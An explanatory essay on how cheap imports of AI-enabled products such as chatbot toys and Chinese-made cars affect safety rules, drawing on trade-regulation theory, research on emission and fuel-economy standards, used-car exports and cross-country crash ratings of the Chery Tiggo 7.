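# Do Cheap Exports of AI-Enabled Products Raise or Lower Safety Standards?

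## Two predictions about cheap imports and safety rules

Product safety rules set the conditions a good must meet before a company may sell it, such as how much lead a toy's paint may contain or how well a car must protect its driver in a crash. Each government writes these rules for its own territory, but many of the goods sold there are imported. These imports now include AI-enabled products, which are physical products whose behaviour depends on a trained model, such as talking toys, humanoid robots and cars with driver assistance. Much of this hardware comes from China, and some of it is getting cheaper fast. In June 2026 the Chinese company Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid robot from 39,900 yuan (about $5,800) to 29,900 yuan, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026).

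Political scientists and lawyers have disagreed for decades about how cheap imports affect the rules of the countries that buy them. The question arises with the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a plastic rabbit with a chatbot inside that its maker markets to children as young as three. In November 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of seven such toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running and told researchers where in a house to look for knives and bleach. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that by early December Amazon had taken down toys from Alilo and seven other brands.

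A country that imports toys like the bunny may also have its own toymakers. Its government could require an independent laboratory to hold long conversations with every chatbot toy before it goes on sale. Testing and better filters cost money, so local toymakers might ask the government to drop the idea, arguing that they cannot compete with factories that face no such requirement. If this government and others give in, the result is a race to the bottom. If the requirement stays, the foreign maker might decide that the market is worth the trouble, repair the toy, and sell the safer version in other countries too. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect.

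### The race to the bottom

The idea of a "race to the bottom" comes from American company law. A business can incorporate in any US state and operate in all the others, and states earn revenue from the companies they charter. States therefore competed for charters by relaxing their requirements, and Delaware won by offering the rules that managers liked best. In the 1990s, critics of free trade applied the same logic to countries. They argued that as factories and capital cross borders more easily, a government that wants to keep them has to lower the cost of doing business, and one way to do that is to weaken labour and environmental rules.

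Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, reviewed the research on this claim and found little support for it. Studies of where firms build plants agreed that environmental rules had little influence on the decision. David Wheeler, who worked with the World Bank, reasoned that if the prediction were true, decades of freer trade should have worsened air pollution everywhere, in poor countries because polluters had moved there and in rich ones because governments had relaxed their rules under pressure. But his data for large cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States showed significant improvements in air quality. Part of the explanation is that pollution control costs most firms little.

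This evidence leaves two doubts. First, a government may decline to raise a standard because it fears for its industry, and nobody can observe the stricter rule it would otherwise have written. Researchers call this regulatory chill. Second, Gareth Porter suspected, without offering systematic evidence, that fast-industrialising countries keep decent rules on paper but hold back on enforcing them for fear of losing business to other poor countries. Both doubts apply to AI-enabled products, the first perhaps more strongly. Rules for chatbots in toys are so new that most governments have nothing specific to loosen, and a race to the bottom would appear mainly as delayed or missing rules.

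### Rules for goods and rules for factories

Wheeler's evidence concerns smoke from factories and vehicles, and the pessimistic prediction should be most likely to hold for factory smoke. A country is in a much stronger position to regulate the safety of the goods themselves. Stewart's *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* (1993) distinguishes product measures, such as limits on pesticide residue in food, from process measures, such as limits on what a plant may discharge into a river.

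A country can apply a product standard to foreign goods by refusing imports that fail it. Home and foreign producers must then meet the same standard in that market, so loosening it gives home producers little advantage there. Loosening it may even hurt them, since firms that already make most of their output to the local standard tend to meet it more cheaply. German brewers complained that Danish brewers had this advantage when Denmark imposed recycling requirements on drinks containers.

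Process rules give a government no such leverage over imports. As Fritz Scharpf pointed out, steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the best emission controls, so an importing country can find nothing wrong with the steel itself. Banning it anyway conflicted with trade law, at least as the law stood when Stewart wrote. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade ruled against an American ban on tuna from Mexican boats that broke US limits on killing dolphins. The European Union's experience fits the distinction well. Jonathan Golub, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, found that the Union often raised product standards towards those of its greener members, while its process standards tended towards the lowest common denominator.

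This protection applies only in the home market, however, so a firm from a strict country still faces cheaper rivals when it sells in a lax country. Governments can also abuse product standards. The United States barred Canadian lobsters smaller than the minimum size it set for its own, despite evidence that lobsters in Canada's colder waters are naturally smaller.

A rule about what the bunny may tell a three-year-old is clearly a product standard. A rule about how the maker trained the model, or on whose data, looks more like a process standard, such as a rule about furnaces, at least where models trained in different ways behave alike. Arguments about trade in AI hardware can go wrong when they treat the two kinds of rule as the same.

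### The California effect and the Brussels effect

Vogel (1995), in *Trading Up*, argued that freer trade often strengthens health, safety and environmental standards, contrary to the view that it always wears them down. California has a large market and a preference for strict consumer and environmental rules, so firms adapt in order to sell there, and other American states have at times ended up with Californian standards as a result. Between countries, the process has a market step and a political step. An exporter first redesigns its goods to keep selling in a rich, strict market. Once it has paid for the redesign, it gains if its own government adopts the same rule, because it can make one product for home and abroad, and local competitors that never exported have to catch up. This puts exporters on the same side as environmental or consumer groups, an alliance that political scientists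 call "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both favoured bans on selling alcohol.

Vogel and Kagan expect the California effect when the rule concerns the product itself, the strict country's market is large compared with the exporter's own, adapting costs little compared with the value of access, and the exporter's main customers are markedly stricter than its home government. George Hoberg and colleagues credited Canada's tighter rules partly to the luck of having the United States as its biggest customer; the pressure would have been quite different if most of its exports had gone to Mexico. A robot maker that sells mainly to countries without robot rules does not meet this last condition. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, described the theory in similar terms and found support for it in developing countries'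 car emission standards.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, took the argument further in *Exporting Standards* (2014). She describes what she calls the Brussels effect, by which European Union rules become global practice without a treaty. Other governments don't have to change their laws for this to happen, because companies often adopt the European rule for their whole output. Sometimes those companies then lobby their home governments for similar rules, and those governments change their laws too.

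She gives five conditions that must all hold. The jurisdiction needs a consumer market so large and rich that exporters can hardly give it up. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to shut out firms that break them. It must want strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot move away to escape them, such as European shoppers, rather than to something like capital, which can leave for another financial centre. Production must also be what she calls non-divisible, meaning that a company cannot keep different standards for different markets, or cannot do so profitably.

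Non-divisibility is the most analytically important factor in Bradford's (2021) *The European Union in a globalised world* because it explains why a company follows one rule worldwide in some cases and takes advantage of lax markets in others. A merger is the extreme case, since two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. Genetically modified crops are harder to divide than they look. A farmer who grows both modified and conventional crops must keep fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers separate, and some farmers have decided to plant only what Europe approves. Films on DVD were easy to divide, as distributors gave the discs region codes and sold different releases at different prices around the world. When goods are this easy to divide, the European Union can get compliance within its own borders but little beyond them.

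### How a country checks a product

Bradford's second condition, regulatory capacity, depends on checks both before and after a product goes on sale. The check before sale, called conformity assessment, establishes whether the product meets the rules. For many goods the maker does this alone, testing the product and keeping a technical file, but for riskier goods the law requires an outside body to take part. In the European Union the maker then signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the maker's own statement that the product meets the Union rules that apply to it, though shoppers often mistake it for a government seal of approval. Once products are on sale, national authorities carry out market surveillance. They inspect goods at the border, buy samples from shops and websites, and can order a seller to withdraw or recall a product. If a country has good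 rules but very few inspectors, the reliability of the marking depends on the honesty of whoever applied it.

### Six outcomes

When a cheap product meets a strict rule, the possible results go beyond "up" and "down". Six of them cover most cases.

- *Spread through the product*: the maker builds to the rules of the strictest market and sells that version everywhere. The literature calls this "de facto" diffusion.
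- *Spread through the law*: another country writes a similar rule, which the literature calls "de jure" diffusion. India banned certain leather chemicals after Germany, the leading buyer of its leather goods, had restricted them.
- *Separate versions*: the maker sells a safer version where rules or buyers demand it and a cheaper one elsewhere.
- *Unenforced rule*: the rule stays strict on paper while goods that break it enter the market. Britain may offer an instance. Campaigners there found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing, as Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*.
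- *Lowered rule*: a government loosens, delays or narrows a rule.
- *Exclusion*: a ban or tariff keeps the product out instead of requiring it to meet a standard. New York has banned toys with built-in AI chatbots, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots*, and a California law will soon stop their sale for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

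Of these outcomes, only the lowered rule is strictly a race to the bottom, and only the two kinds of spread support Vogel's and Bradford's predictions. Separate versions protect buyers in strict countries but don't change protection elsewhere. An unenforced rule can do as much harm to a child as a lowered one, but a researcher who compares only statutes will miss the lack of enforcement. The outcomes can also occur together, as when one country bans a toy and another fails to enforce its rules against it.

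### One version or two

A maker facing a strict rule in some markets can sell the strict version everywhere or make a second, cheaper version for lax markets, where nobody requires the extra safety. Suppose that meeting the strict rule adds *c* dollars to the cost of each unit, and that the maker sells *q* units in lax markets. Selling the strict version everywhere adds *c* × *q* dollars to the maker's costs in those markets. Units for the strict market cost *c* more either way, so they don't affect the choice. Making a second version avoids the extra *c* × *q* but adds *F*, the cost of designing and testing that version plus whatever the maker loses by running two smaller production lines instead of one large one. One version for all markets is cheaper when *c* × *q* is less than *F*. Stewart described the same trade-off, in which a firm that sells the strict product abroad has a cost disadvantage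 and a firm that makes a separate one may give up economies of scale.

Suppose the safer version costs $40 more per unit and adding a second version costs $5 million. If the maker sells 50,000 units in lax markets, building them all to the strict rule costs only $2 million, so everyone gets the safer product. If it sells 500,000 units there, doing so costs $20 million, and the maker does better with two versions. Two versions become cheaper above 125,000 units. Higher sales in lax markets therefore work against the California effect.

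The maker can also stay out of the strict market. Suppose it could sell 50,000 units there at a profit of $100 each before the $40 of extra safety cost, or $3 million in total after it. If it also sells 50,000 units in lax markets, building those to the strict standard adds $2 million of unneeded safety cost, and entering is still profitable. If it sells 500,000 units in lax markets, the cheapest way to enter is to make a second version for $5 million, which is more than the $3 million it would earn, so it stays out. Something similar happened with beef. The European ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle closed an important export market to the United States, but American rules did not change because the cost of changing was substantial.

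This assumes that the strict country enforces its rule. A maker that gets the cheap version past inspectors saves $40 on each of the 50,000 units, or $2 million. If getting caught would cost it $10 million in seized stock, fines and lost sales, cheating pays on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in five. A seller with no brand to protect and no assets in the country has far less to lose, so the chance of getting caught would have to be much higher to deter it.

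Reputation has the opposite effect. Bradford notes that some companies could easily make a cheaper version but choose not to, because they want a uniform brand and cannot risk telling some customers that they matter less than Europeans. In the formula, this makes *F* larger. How much larger depends on whether buyers know the brand, and buyers of the cheapest goods often do not.

AI-enabled products differ from others in that their safety features are often software. A carmaker that wants a weaker body for one region needs different steel and different tools. A toymaker that wants a looser chat filter there may need only a setting that depends on where the buyer activates the toy, in which case *F* falls close to zero. The strict version's extra cost per unit falls too, but seldom to zero, because a second model that checks each reply uses computing power in every conversation, and a filter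 that cuts chats short may lose the company subscribers. If, using invented figures again, the strict version costs an extra $2 per unit and creating the second version costs $50,000, selling the strict version everywhere stops being the cheaper choice at 25,000 units.

| Case (invented figures) | Extra cost per unit, *c* | Units to lax markets, *q* | *c* × *q* | Cost of second version, *F* | Cheaper choice |
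|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware feature, small lax market | $40 | 50,000 | $2 million | $5 million | One version |
| Hardware feature, large lax market | $40 | 500,000 | $20 million | $5 million | Two versions |
| Software feature, small lax market | $2 | 50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Two versions |

So the calculation predicts separate versions for most software features, even at volumes where a hardware feature would spread. Bradford wrote in 2014 that new technology might let companies divide services that they had to run to a single standard at the time. The prediction is weaker if *c* is zero, because the strict setting then costs nothing anywhere and a cautious maker may leave it on for everyone to save trouble. Carmakers that sell the same driver-assistance system in several countries offer a good test of which case is more common.

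Software updates can also change a toy after it has passed a safety check. FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear, held long conversations about sex in PIRG's 2025 tests, and the company temporarily suspended sales. In the 2026 tests, the bear cut such conversations off. A maker that can fix a toy through its software can also make it worse, and Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may have changed by February. Conformity assessment before sale covers only the software the toy has at the time, so only later market surveillance can catch problems introduced by an update.

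## Car exhaust and fuel-economy rules

Exhaust rules are the oldest and best-measured test of the two predictions. Governments began limiting exhaust from new cars in the 1960s and 1970s, and most countries that followed copied American or European limits, so researchers can compare their rules on one scale. In 1970 the United States ordered a 90% cut in carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from new cars. Carmakers did not yet have the technology, and the government postponed the full requirement until 1983.

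Countries that sold cars to Americans reacted quickly. Japan had tighter rules of its own in force by 1978, before the United States did (Saikawa 2013, *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*). Germany and Britain, Europe's two big car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed the idea, and Europe settled on milder limits. In the 1980s Germany pushed the European Community to adopt stricter ones. German voters were worried about acid rain, and German carmakers already built cars to American rules, so they stood to gain an advantage over their European rivals, at least for a while.

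By 1976, only the United States and Japan had adopted emission limits strict enough to require a catalytic converter, the device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The number of countries with such limits rose to 46 by 2000 and 67 by 2009, though no worldwide treaty required them. Thirty-six of the 67 were developing countries, including China, India, Bangladesh and Nepal.

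### Why poorer countries copied the limits

Saikawa tested whether export markets were the reason. She followed 129 countries from 1980 to 2000 and recorded the year each first adopted limits of that strictness. She used a logistic regression adjusted for rare events to estimate the odds that a country without such limits adopts them in a given year. The main explanatory variable is the share of the country's car exports, by value, that went to countries with such limits the year before. The model also controls for income, transport emissions, foreign aid, European Union membership and the number of countries that had already adopted the limits.

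The coefficient on the export share is 1.79 for all countries and 2.16 for developing countries alone. The first means that a country sending all its car exports to regulated markets has about six times the odds of adopting the rule as a similar country sending none there. Adoption was rare, though, so the yearly chances are small even when the odds ratio is large. If a country that sells nothing to regulated markets has a 1% chance of adopting each year, about the average rate in the data, a similar country sending half its car exports there would have about a 2.4% chance. Over twenty years, their chances of adopting would be about 18% and 39%.

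Countries that exported cars to few markets and had small shares in them were also more likely to adopt emission standards. Saikawa interprets this as exporters using clean technology to stand out from competitors. Neither foreign aid nor carbon dioxide from transport, her proxy for local air pollution, made a detectable difference.

China illustrates the mechanism and also why it is hard to prove. Until the early 1990s, its carmakers built almost entirely for domestic buyers. Saikawa interviewed 41 managers, researchers, officials and professors in China in 2008 and 2009, and learned that firms with cleaner technology had lobbied for the European limits. The government adopted the limits in 2000 over strong opposition from domestic firms, once it was sure they would not hurt an industry it wanted to build up. But a government that wants to build up its car industry may both promote exports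 to rich countries and copy their rules, in which case the exports need not have caused the rules. Saikawa's estimates use the previous year's exports, which makes it less likely that the rules caused the exports but can't rule out a common cause. The estimates also rest on a few dozen decisions at most, because adoption happened in only about 1% of her 2,096 yearly observations.

Perkins and Neumayer measured how strict the rules were as well as whether a country had them. They graded up to 147 developing countries in 2008 on a scale from 0, for no limits or limits looser than the European Union's Euro 1 standard of 1992, to 4, for limits equivalent to Euro 4. Euro 1 allowed a petrol car to emit 2.72 grams of carbon monoxide per kilometre, and Euro 4 allowed 1 gram. For each country, they multiplied the value of its car and parts exports to each destination by that destination's grade and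 added up the results, so a country scores high if it exports a lot of cars and parts to countries with strict limits.

A country one standard deviation higher on this score had 90% higher odds of being a grade stricter. One standard deviation more foreign investment in its car industry was associated with 45% higher odds, but that result was no longer statistically significant after controlling for general openness to trade and investment. General openness made no detectable difference in the 2008 comparison. Strictness was linked to who bought a country's cars rather than to its general openness, as Vogel's theory predicts.

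Perkins and Neumayer then followed about 150 countries from 1993 to 2008, comparing each country only with itself in other years. This controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography or a long-standing preference for regulation. The export result held. The investment result did not, but they gave this little weight because the investment data had so many gaps. The panel is better evidence of causation than Saikawa's model. Still, a booming car industry raises a country's export score and could also lead to stricter rules in other ways, such as by giving regulators more expertise.

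Both studies count written rules for new cars, and neither measures enforcement or what cars on the road emit. They are strong evidence against a race to the bottom in the written rules. When Saikawa published in 2013, no country had ever rescinded its exhaust limits.

### Japan's subsidy and American cars

A study of laws cannot detect standards that spread through the products themselves. Ito, Sallee and Smith measured this kind of spread directly in *Global Policy Spillovers* (2026). In 2009 Japan began paying buyers of new cars roughly $700 to $1,500, or 5 to 10% of the average price, if the model beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. The government judged each model separately, which gave carmakers a reason to improve individual models and not just their fleet average. In 2013 it replaced the subsidy with a tax exemption, so the incentive continued.

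Japanese carmakers sold 94 models in both Japan and the United States from model years 2003 to 2019, and another 42 in the United States but not in Japan. Japan's subsidy gave them a reason to improve the shared models but not the America-only ones. American petrol prices and buyers' tastes affected both groups. If the shared models improved more after 2009 than the others, the extra improvement is a fair estimate of the subsidy's effect on cars sold in the United States. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

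Fuel economy in the two groups followed similar trends until 2009 and then diverged over several years, as expected when makers redesign a model only every few years. The shared models gained 8.65% in fuel economy in the United States when the calculation allowed separate time trends for each maker and for cars and trucks. Other versions gave gains of about 7% to 11%. In Japan, the same models gained 25.2%.

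The American gain divided by the Japanese gain is 0.34, an incomplete pass-through in which only about a third of the Japanese improvement carried over to America. The ratio would be 1 if makers sold one identical design everywhere and 0 if they designed each version separately. Car models share some components across countries and differ in others.

Two further results suggest why the ratio fell between these extremes. The spillover was larger for models built mostly in one place and shipped to several markets, and smaller for models whose Japanese and American versions already differed in fuel economy in 2009. Ito and his co-authors represent the spillover by including the term *γ* × *e*ⱼ × *e*ᵤ in the fixed cost of redesigning a model, where *e*ⱼ and *e*ᵤ are the fuel economy of its Japanese and American versions. They estimated *γ* to be negative, which means that improving the Japanese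 version makes it cheaper to improve the American one.

Both estimates are uncertain, the Japanese gain more so than the American one. Every car in Japan could qualify for the subsidy, so the researchers had no unaffected group there and used the America-only models for comparison. The margin of error for the 25.2% Japanese gain runs from about zero to 57%, and the American one from about 3% to 14%, so "a third" is a best guess.

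The American government also tightened fuel-economy rules from 2012. Ito and colleagues reply that Japanese makers already beat the old requirement easily. Toyota's imported cars averaged 39.4 miles per gallon in 2009, when the requirement was 27.5. This answers the concern about the American rules better for the early years than for the later ones, although the separate trends for cars and trucks help.

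As a further check, the paper repeats the comparison for American brands, which sell too few cars in Japan for the subsidy to matter to them, and reports no effect. Two of its three estimates are close to zero, but the third shows the shared American models falling about 7% behind, a gap not easily explained by chance. That result is evidence against the rival explanation that internationally sold cars were improving anyway, but it also suggests that the method picks up some noise.

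### The spillover multiplier

Although the American versions improved less, most of the climate benefit occurred in the United States. Ito and colleagues define a spillover multiplier, which is the carbon dioxide saved in both countries divided by the carbon dioxide saved in Japan. Americans drove 11,218 miles per vehicle in 2009 and the Japanese 3,206, and the shared models sold more than twice as many units in the United States. The yearly saving came to about 1,494,000 tonnes there and 338,000 tonnes in Japan:

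multiplier = 1 + 1,494,000 / 338,000 = 5.42

The simpler calculation leaves out competitors, which may improve their own cars to keep up or let fuel economy worsen if buyers move away. The researchers therefore built a model of the American and Japanese markets in which every maker can change prices and fuel economy, and compared results with and without the subsidy. With the subsidy, the other cars on the American market used about 2% less fuel, while the unsubsidised cars in Japan used about 3% more. The savings came to 2.27 million tonnes a year in the United States and 0.75 million in Japan, for a multiplier of 4.04. Both totals are higher than in the simpler calculation. Japan's rises proportionally more, presumably because the model counts every subsidised car there, including those never sold in America.

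The same comparison gave an improvement of about 8% in Germany and 15% to 33% in India, though the Indian data contain fewer than 150 observations.

Ito and colleagues name three conditions for the spillover to matter: the market with the policy must be a large part of the firm's worldwide business, a design change for one market must make the same change cheaper elsewhere, and the market receiving the spillover must be big. Japan's share of worldwide sales, around 15 to 20% for most of its major carmakers, was large enough.

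### Engines travel better than converters

Drivers want fuel economy, which is not true of most regulated features. Ito and colleagues estimated that American and Japanese buyers both pay for it, Americans somewhat more. An American who buys the improved car spends less on petrol, so the maker can recover some of the cost of the redesign.

A catalytic converter doesn't benefit the car's buyer, so carmakers have little reason to fit a better one than the law requires. Perkins and Neumayer describe how a manufacturer picks an engine that can meet the strictest rule among the markets where a model is sold, then uses that engine in the laxer markets too. But it generally chooses the converter to suit each country's rule, because more efficient converters cost significantly more to make. One country's strict rule can therefore determine the engine used everywhere without determining the converter.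 Designing a second engine is expensive, while fitting a cheaper converter costs little extra and saves money on every car.

The cleaner technology also needs cleaner fuel, and refineries seldom upgrade until a government makes them. Even if a carmaker is willing to sell its best version in a country with lax rules, the local petrol may ruin it. Peru dealt with this by setting the same start date, October 2024, for its Euro 6 limits and for low-sulphur fuel.

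### Old cars and weak rules

The evidence so far concerns new cars, but in many poorer countries the number of cars grows mainly through second-hand imports. *Used Vehicles and the Environment* (2021), an update by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), reports that the European Union, Japan, the United States and South Korea exported about 23 million used cars and other light vehicles between 2015 and 2020, counting trade inside the Union. About two-thirds went to developing and transitional countries, and Africa received 5.6 million. UNEP (2020) had warned that millions of the used vehicles exported from Europe, the United States and Japan were of poor quality.

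Some exported used cars are in worse condition than their age suggests. *Safer and Cleaner Used Vehicle Programme* (Baskin, 2026), a presentation for UNEP, lists airbags and seatbelt mechanisms among the parts that people remove before export. In RAC's *Airbags flogged on the black market*, Rob de Jong of UNEP called it unethical for rich countries to export cars that are not roadworthy on their own roads, and asked why the importing countries had waited so long to set minimum standards.

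The export mechanism helps explain the wait, because a country that only imports cars has no exporters to lobby for stricter limits. Saikawa found that every country outside the European Union with comprehensive exhaust limits exported cars. A country that only imports may also have used-car dealers and buyers who want low prices. In July 2026, Nigeria cut its levy on used imports from 15% to 5% while adding a green tax on some vehicles, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

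The written rules on used-car imports have become stricter. UNEP grades the rules of 146 developing and transitional countries, and in 2020 it rated 81 of them weak or very weak. That number fell to 66 in 2021 and, by Baskin's figures, to 57 in 2023. Between 2020 and 2023, the number rated good or very good rose from 47 to 71. The other 18 countries ban used imports altogether. Much of the early progress came when the 15 members of the Economic Community of West African States agreed on emission limits equivalent to Euro 4 from January 2021. According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative, which campaigns for more efficient vehicles, the agreement also bars light vehicles more than five years old. UNEP had supported the agreement, so the pressure came through an international campaign and a regional bloc and had little to do with export markets.

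Putting these rules into practice has taken longer. UNEP rated Ghana's rules good in August 2021, but the country's standards authority announced only in August 2026 that full enforcement, with compulsory inspection before export, would begin that October (Ghanaian Times, *Unsafe used vehicles to be blocked under new GSA standards*, 2026). The seven East African Community countries adopted similar limits in 2022, and UNDP (2023) reported that some were applying them while others were still writing them into national standards. Kenya, one of the seven, has an age limit that is simple to check from a car's papers. From January 2027 it will admit only vehicles first registered in 2020 or later (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

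Namibia is reconsidering its ban on importing cars more than 12 years old because the ban may only have raised prices. The ban followed complaints by vehicle dealers that old imports could hurt local businesses. In June 2026 the finance minister, Ericah Shafudah, said the policy "did not stop these vehicles from entering the market", according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026), but she gave no figures. If the government drops the ban, weak enforcement will have led to a looser rule.

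But the used-car trade can also bring cleaner cars to importing countries. A car built to Euro 4 in Germany still has its Euro 4 engine when it reaches Accra ten years later, and if nobody has stripped it, the buyer benefits from the European standard. According to Baskin, vehicles that meet Euro 4 or better emit as much as 80 to 90% less than older ones. Importing governments can also influence which cars arrive. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative reports a large increase in imports of used hybrids to Mauritius after the country offered tax incentives for low-emission vehicles.

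New vehicles built cheaply for markets with lax rules don't carry over stricter standards from elsewhere. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *New Routes, New Rules* describes growing exports of affordable electric two- and three-wheelers from China and India to Africa. Many governments there have no common import standards and lack the capacity to enforce the standards they do have. Buyers of these vehicles are in much the same position as buyers of a cheap AI toy in a country with no toy industry and few inspectors.

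### How far the findings carry over to safety

Exporters of toys or robots may also lobby their governments to copy strict foreign rules, since nothing about this mechanism is specific to exhaust. But the lobbying would affect the rules of producing countries, which for much AI hardware means China. The car studies suggest that China's rules will depend partly on how much of its output goes to strict markets. Countries that only import the products, like the used-car importers, would have no exporting industry to lobby for better rules.

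Exhaust limits are also unusually easy to copy. A laboratory runs the car through a fixed driving cycle and measures grams per kilometre, so a government with little expertise can write "Euro 4" into law and rely on tests that others designed. There is no comparable scale for what a talking toy may say to a child, so a government copying another country's rule would also have to copy a lot of judgement about how to test the toys.

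Ito and colleagues suggest that product safety rules could spread as fuel economy did, and they give examples from outside the car industry. After the European Union's 2022 directive on charging ports, for instance, Apple put USB-C sockets on its later iPhones worldwide instead of keeping a separate version. Their data include no measure of safety, and they found no significant spillover to the car features they did check, such as weight, wheelbase and horsepower. The fuel-economy subsidy gave makers no direct reason to change those features, so the lack of spillover is weak evidence either way.

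The finding that spillovers are larger for models built in one place is encouraging for goods that come mostly from Chinese factories. The catalytic converter is a less encouraging precedent, because a software safety filter is even easier to vary by market. It also matters whether buyers notice the feature. Drivers see the benefit of fuel economy at every fill-up, but parents who would surely prefer a toy that does not discuss knives with a three-year-old cannot check this in the shop.

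The multiplier of four should not be applied to safety. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a car emits it, so Japan gains when American cars emit less. But a safer toy protects only the child who has it, so a government that sets a strict toy rule gains nothing from safer toys abroad.

In crash protection, the body shell may resemble the engine, while airbags may resemble the catalytic converter, since a carmaker can leave out some airbags to save money. Crash tests of the same model in different countries can show how carmakers handle both features.

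## Crash safety of one car model in different countries

Crash ratings make it possible to compare the cars a carmaker sells under one name in different countries. New Car Assessment Programmes (NCAPs) are independent bodies that crash new cars in a laboratory and rate them, usually from zero to five stars. The ratings are advice to buyers and have no legal force, so a zero-star car can stay on sale if it meets the country's minimum rules. Europe, Latin America, South-East Asia, and Australia and New Zealand each have a programme, and Global NCAP, a British charity, tests cars sold in Africa. Between July 2025 and February 2026, four of these bodies rated the Tiggo 7, a family SUV from the Chinese carmaker Chery.

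### The Tiggo 7 in four programmes

Euro NCAP, the European programme, gave the Tiggo 7 four stars in July 2025. In a side impact, a curtain airbag should drop along the windows and keep heads away from the glass. The Tiggo's did not deploy correctly. Chery corrected the installation, but in a second test the airbag came unclipped from the rail above the doors (Euro NCAP, 2025). The car lost all its points for the ten-year-old dummy in that test, according to Euro NCAP's *Chery TIGGO 7* (2025).

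Chery then redesigned the airbag, which worked when Euro NCAP reassessed the car in October 2025. In Euro NCAP's *Chery TIGGO 7 (reassessment)* (2025), child protection rose from 77% to 85% and adult protection from 80% to 82%. The points for frontal and rear impacts, pedestrians and driver assistance stayed the same, so the redesigned airbag alone earned the car its fifth star. Chery was already launching the car across Europe when the fault came to light, so the pressure to fix it seems to have come from the rating rather than the law.

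In Australia and New Zealand the car scored almost the same, 82% for adults and 86% for children. According to ANCAP's *Chery Tiggo 7* (2025), airbags that protect the head in a side impact are standard on every version there. ASEAN NCAP, South-East Asia's programme, gave the plug-in hybrid five stars in December. In Malaysia Chery fits eight airbags across the range, according to ZigWheels' *Chery Tiggo 7 becomes only Chinese SUV with four global five-star safety*.

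Makwala King (2026) noted in *Chery Tiggo 7 Pro performs poorly in NCAP safety test* that the South African result came in February 2026, the month after Chery ranked third among carmakers by sales there. Global NCAP gave the Tiggo 7 Pro two stars for adult protection and three for children. Curtain airbags were optional, as were automatic emergency braking and lane assistance, the features that make the car an AI-enabled product.

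The car protected the dummies well when a moving barrier hit it from the side. A pole or a tree is more dangerous to the head because it can reach in at window height, but Global NCAP did not run the pole test because the car did not have head protection as standard. In the frontal test, the body shell was unstable and could not have withstood a heavier load, according to Global NCAP's *Chery TIGGO 7 PRO* (2026), whereas Euro NCAP had found the passenger compartment of the Tiggo it tested stable.

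| Programme | Date | Version | Curtain airbags | Adult score | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | July 2025 | Tiggo 7 plug-in hybrid | Fitted, came loose | 80% | 4 |
| Euro NCAP, retest | October 2025 | Same, airbag redesigned | Fitted, worked | 82% | 5 |
| ANCAP (Australia, New Zealand) | 2025 | All Tiggo 7 versions | Standard | 82% | 5 |
| ASEAN NCAP | December 2025 | Tiggo 7 plug-in hybrid | Standard in Malaysia | Different scale | 5 |
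| Global NCAP (South Africa) | February 2026 | Tiggo 7 Pro, entry-level | Optional | 26.05 of 34 points | 2 |

Global NCAP tested an older generation of the car, which Chery still sold in South Africa. The car's age does not explain the missing airbags, because the entry-level version of the current generation, the Tiggo 7 Prime, also lacks them, according to the South African Automobile Association. Chery varies the airbags by country, as carmakers do with catalytic converters. The results do not show whether Chery uses the same body shell everywhere, as carmakers often do with engines, because the unstable shell belonged to the older generation and went through a different frontal test.

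### Why stars from different programmes do not compare

Cars with the same model name can differ between countries, and equivalent cars can have different names. Australia's crash-test programme once gave five stars to a "Tiggo 7 Pro", but the equivalent car in South Africa is the Tiggo 7 Pro Max, according to Chery South Africa's *Chery’s TIGGO 7 PRO Receives Five-Star ANCAP Rating*. Hyundai builds the European i20 in Turkey and the South African one in India, according to TopAuto's *Major warning for Chery owners in South Africa*. Euro NCAP warns that its ratings apply only to cars built to European specifications.

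The tests differ too. In Euro NCAP's frontal offset test, the car and a 1,400 kg trolley collide, each moving at 50 km/h. Global NCAP uses an older design, in which the car hits a fixed barrier. Euro NCAP also runs a full-width frontal crash, a pole test and checks for whiplash, and it scores how well the car avoids pedestrians and other vehicles. ASEAN NCAP runs two crash tests, one frontal and one side, and gives a fifth of its 100 points to motorcyclist safety. It halved the points for the side impact and awarded points for head protection equipment instead, to get more curtain airbags into the region's cars, according to ASEAN NCAP's *Result Announcement of Chery iCAUR V23 TIGGO 7 PHEV* (2025). Only the European and Australian tests are similar enough for a rough comparison.

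The conversion of points into stars causes the most confusion. The South African Tiggo earned 26.05 of 34 adult points, or 77%, close to the European 82%, but it got only two stars because a car must also meet separate requirements, such as the pole test. The Toyota Yaris Cross also scored 77% for adults in Latin America in 2025, with a stable body and six airbags, and it also got two stars, mainly because of missing speed assistance and too little automatic braking. Latin NCAP's *Top safety for Kia EV4 and Volkswagen New Tiguan* (2025) reports that the Volkswagen Tiguan got five stars in the same round despite an unstable body, because its airbags and belts made up for it.

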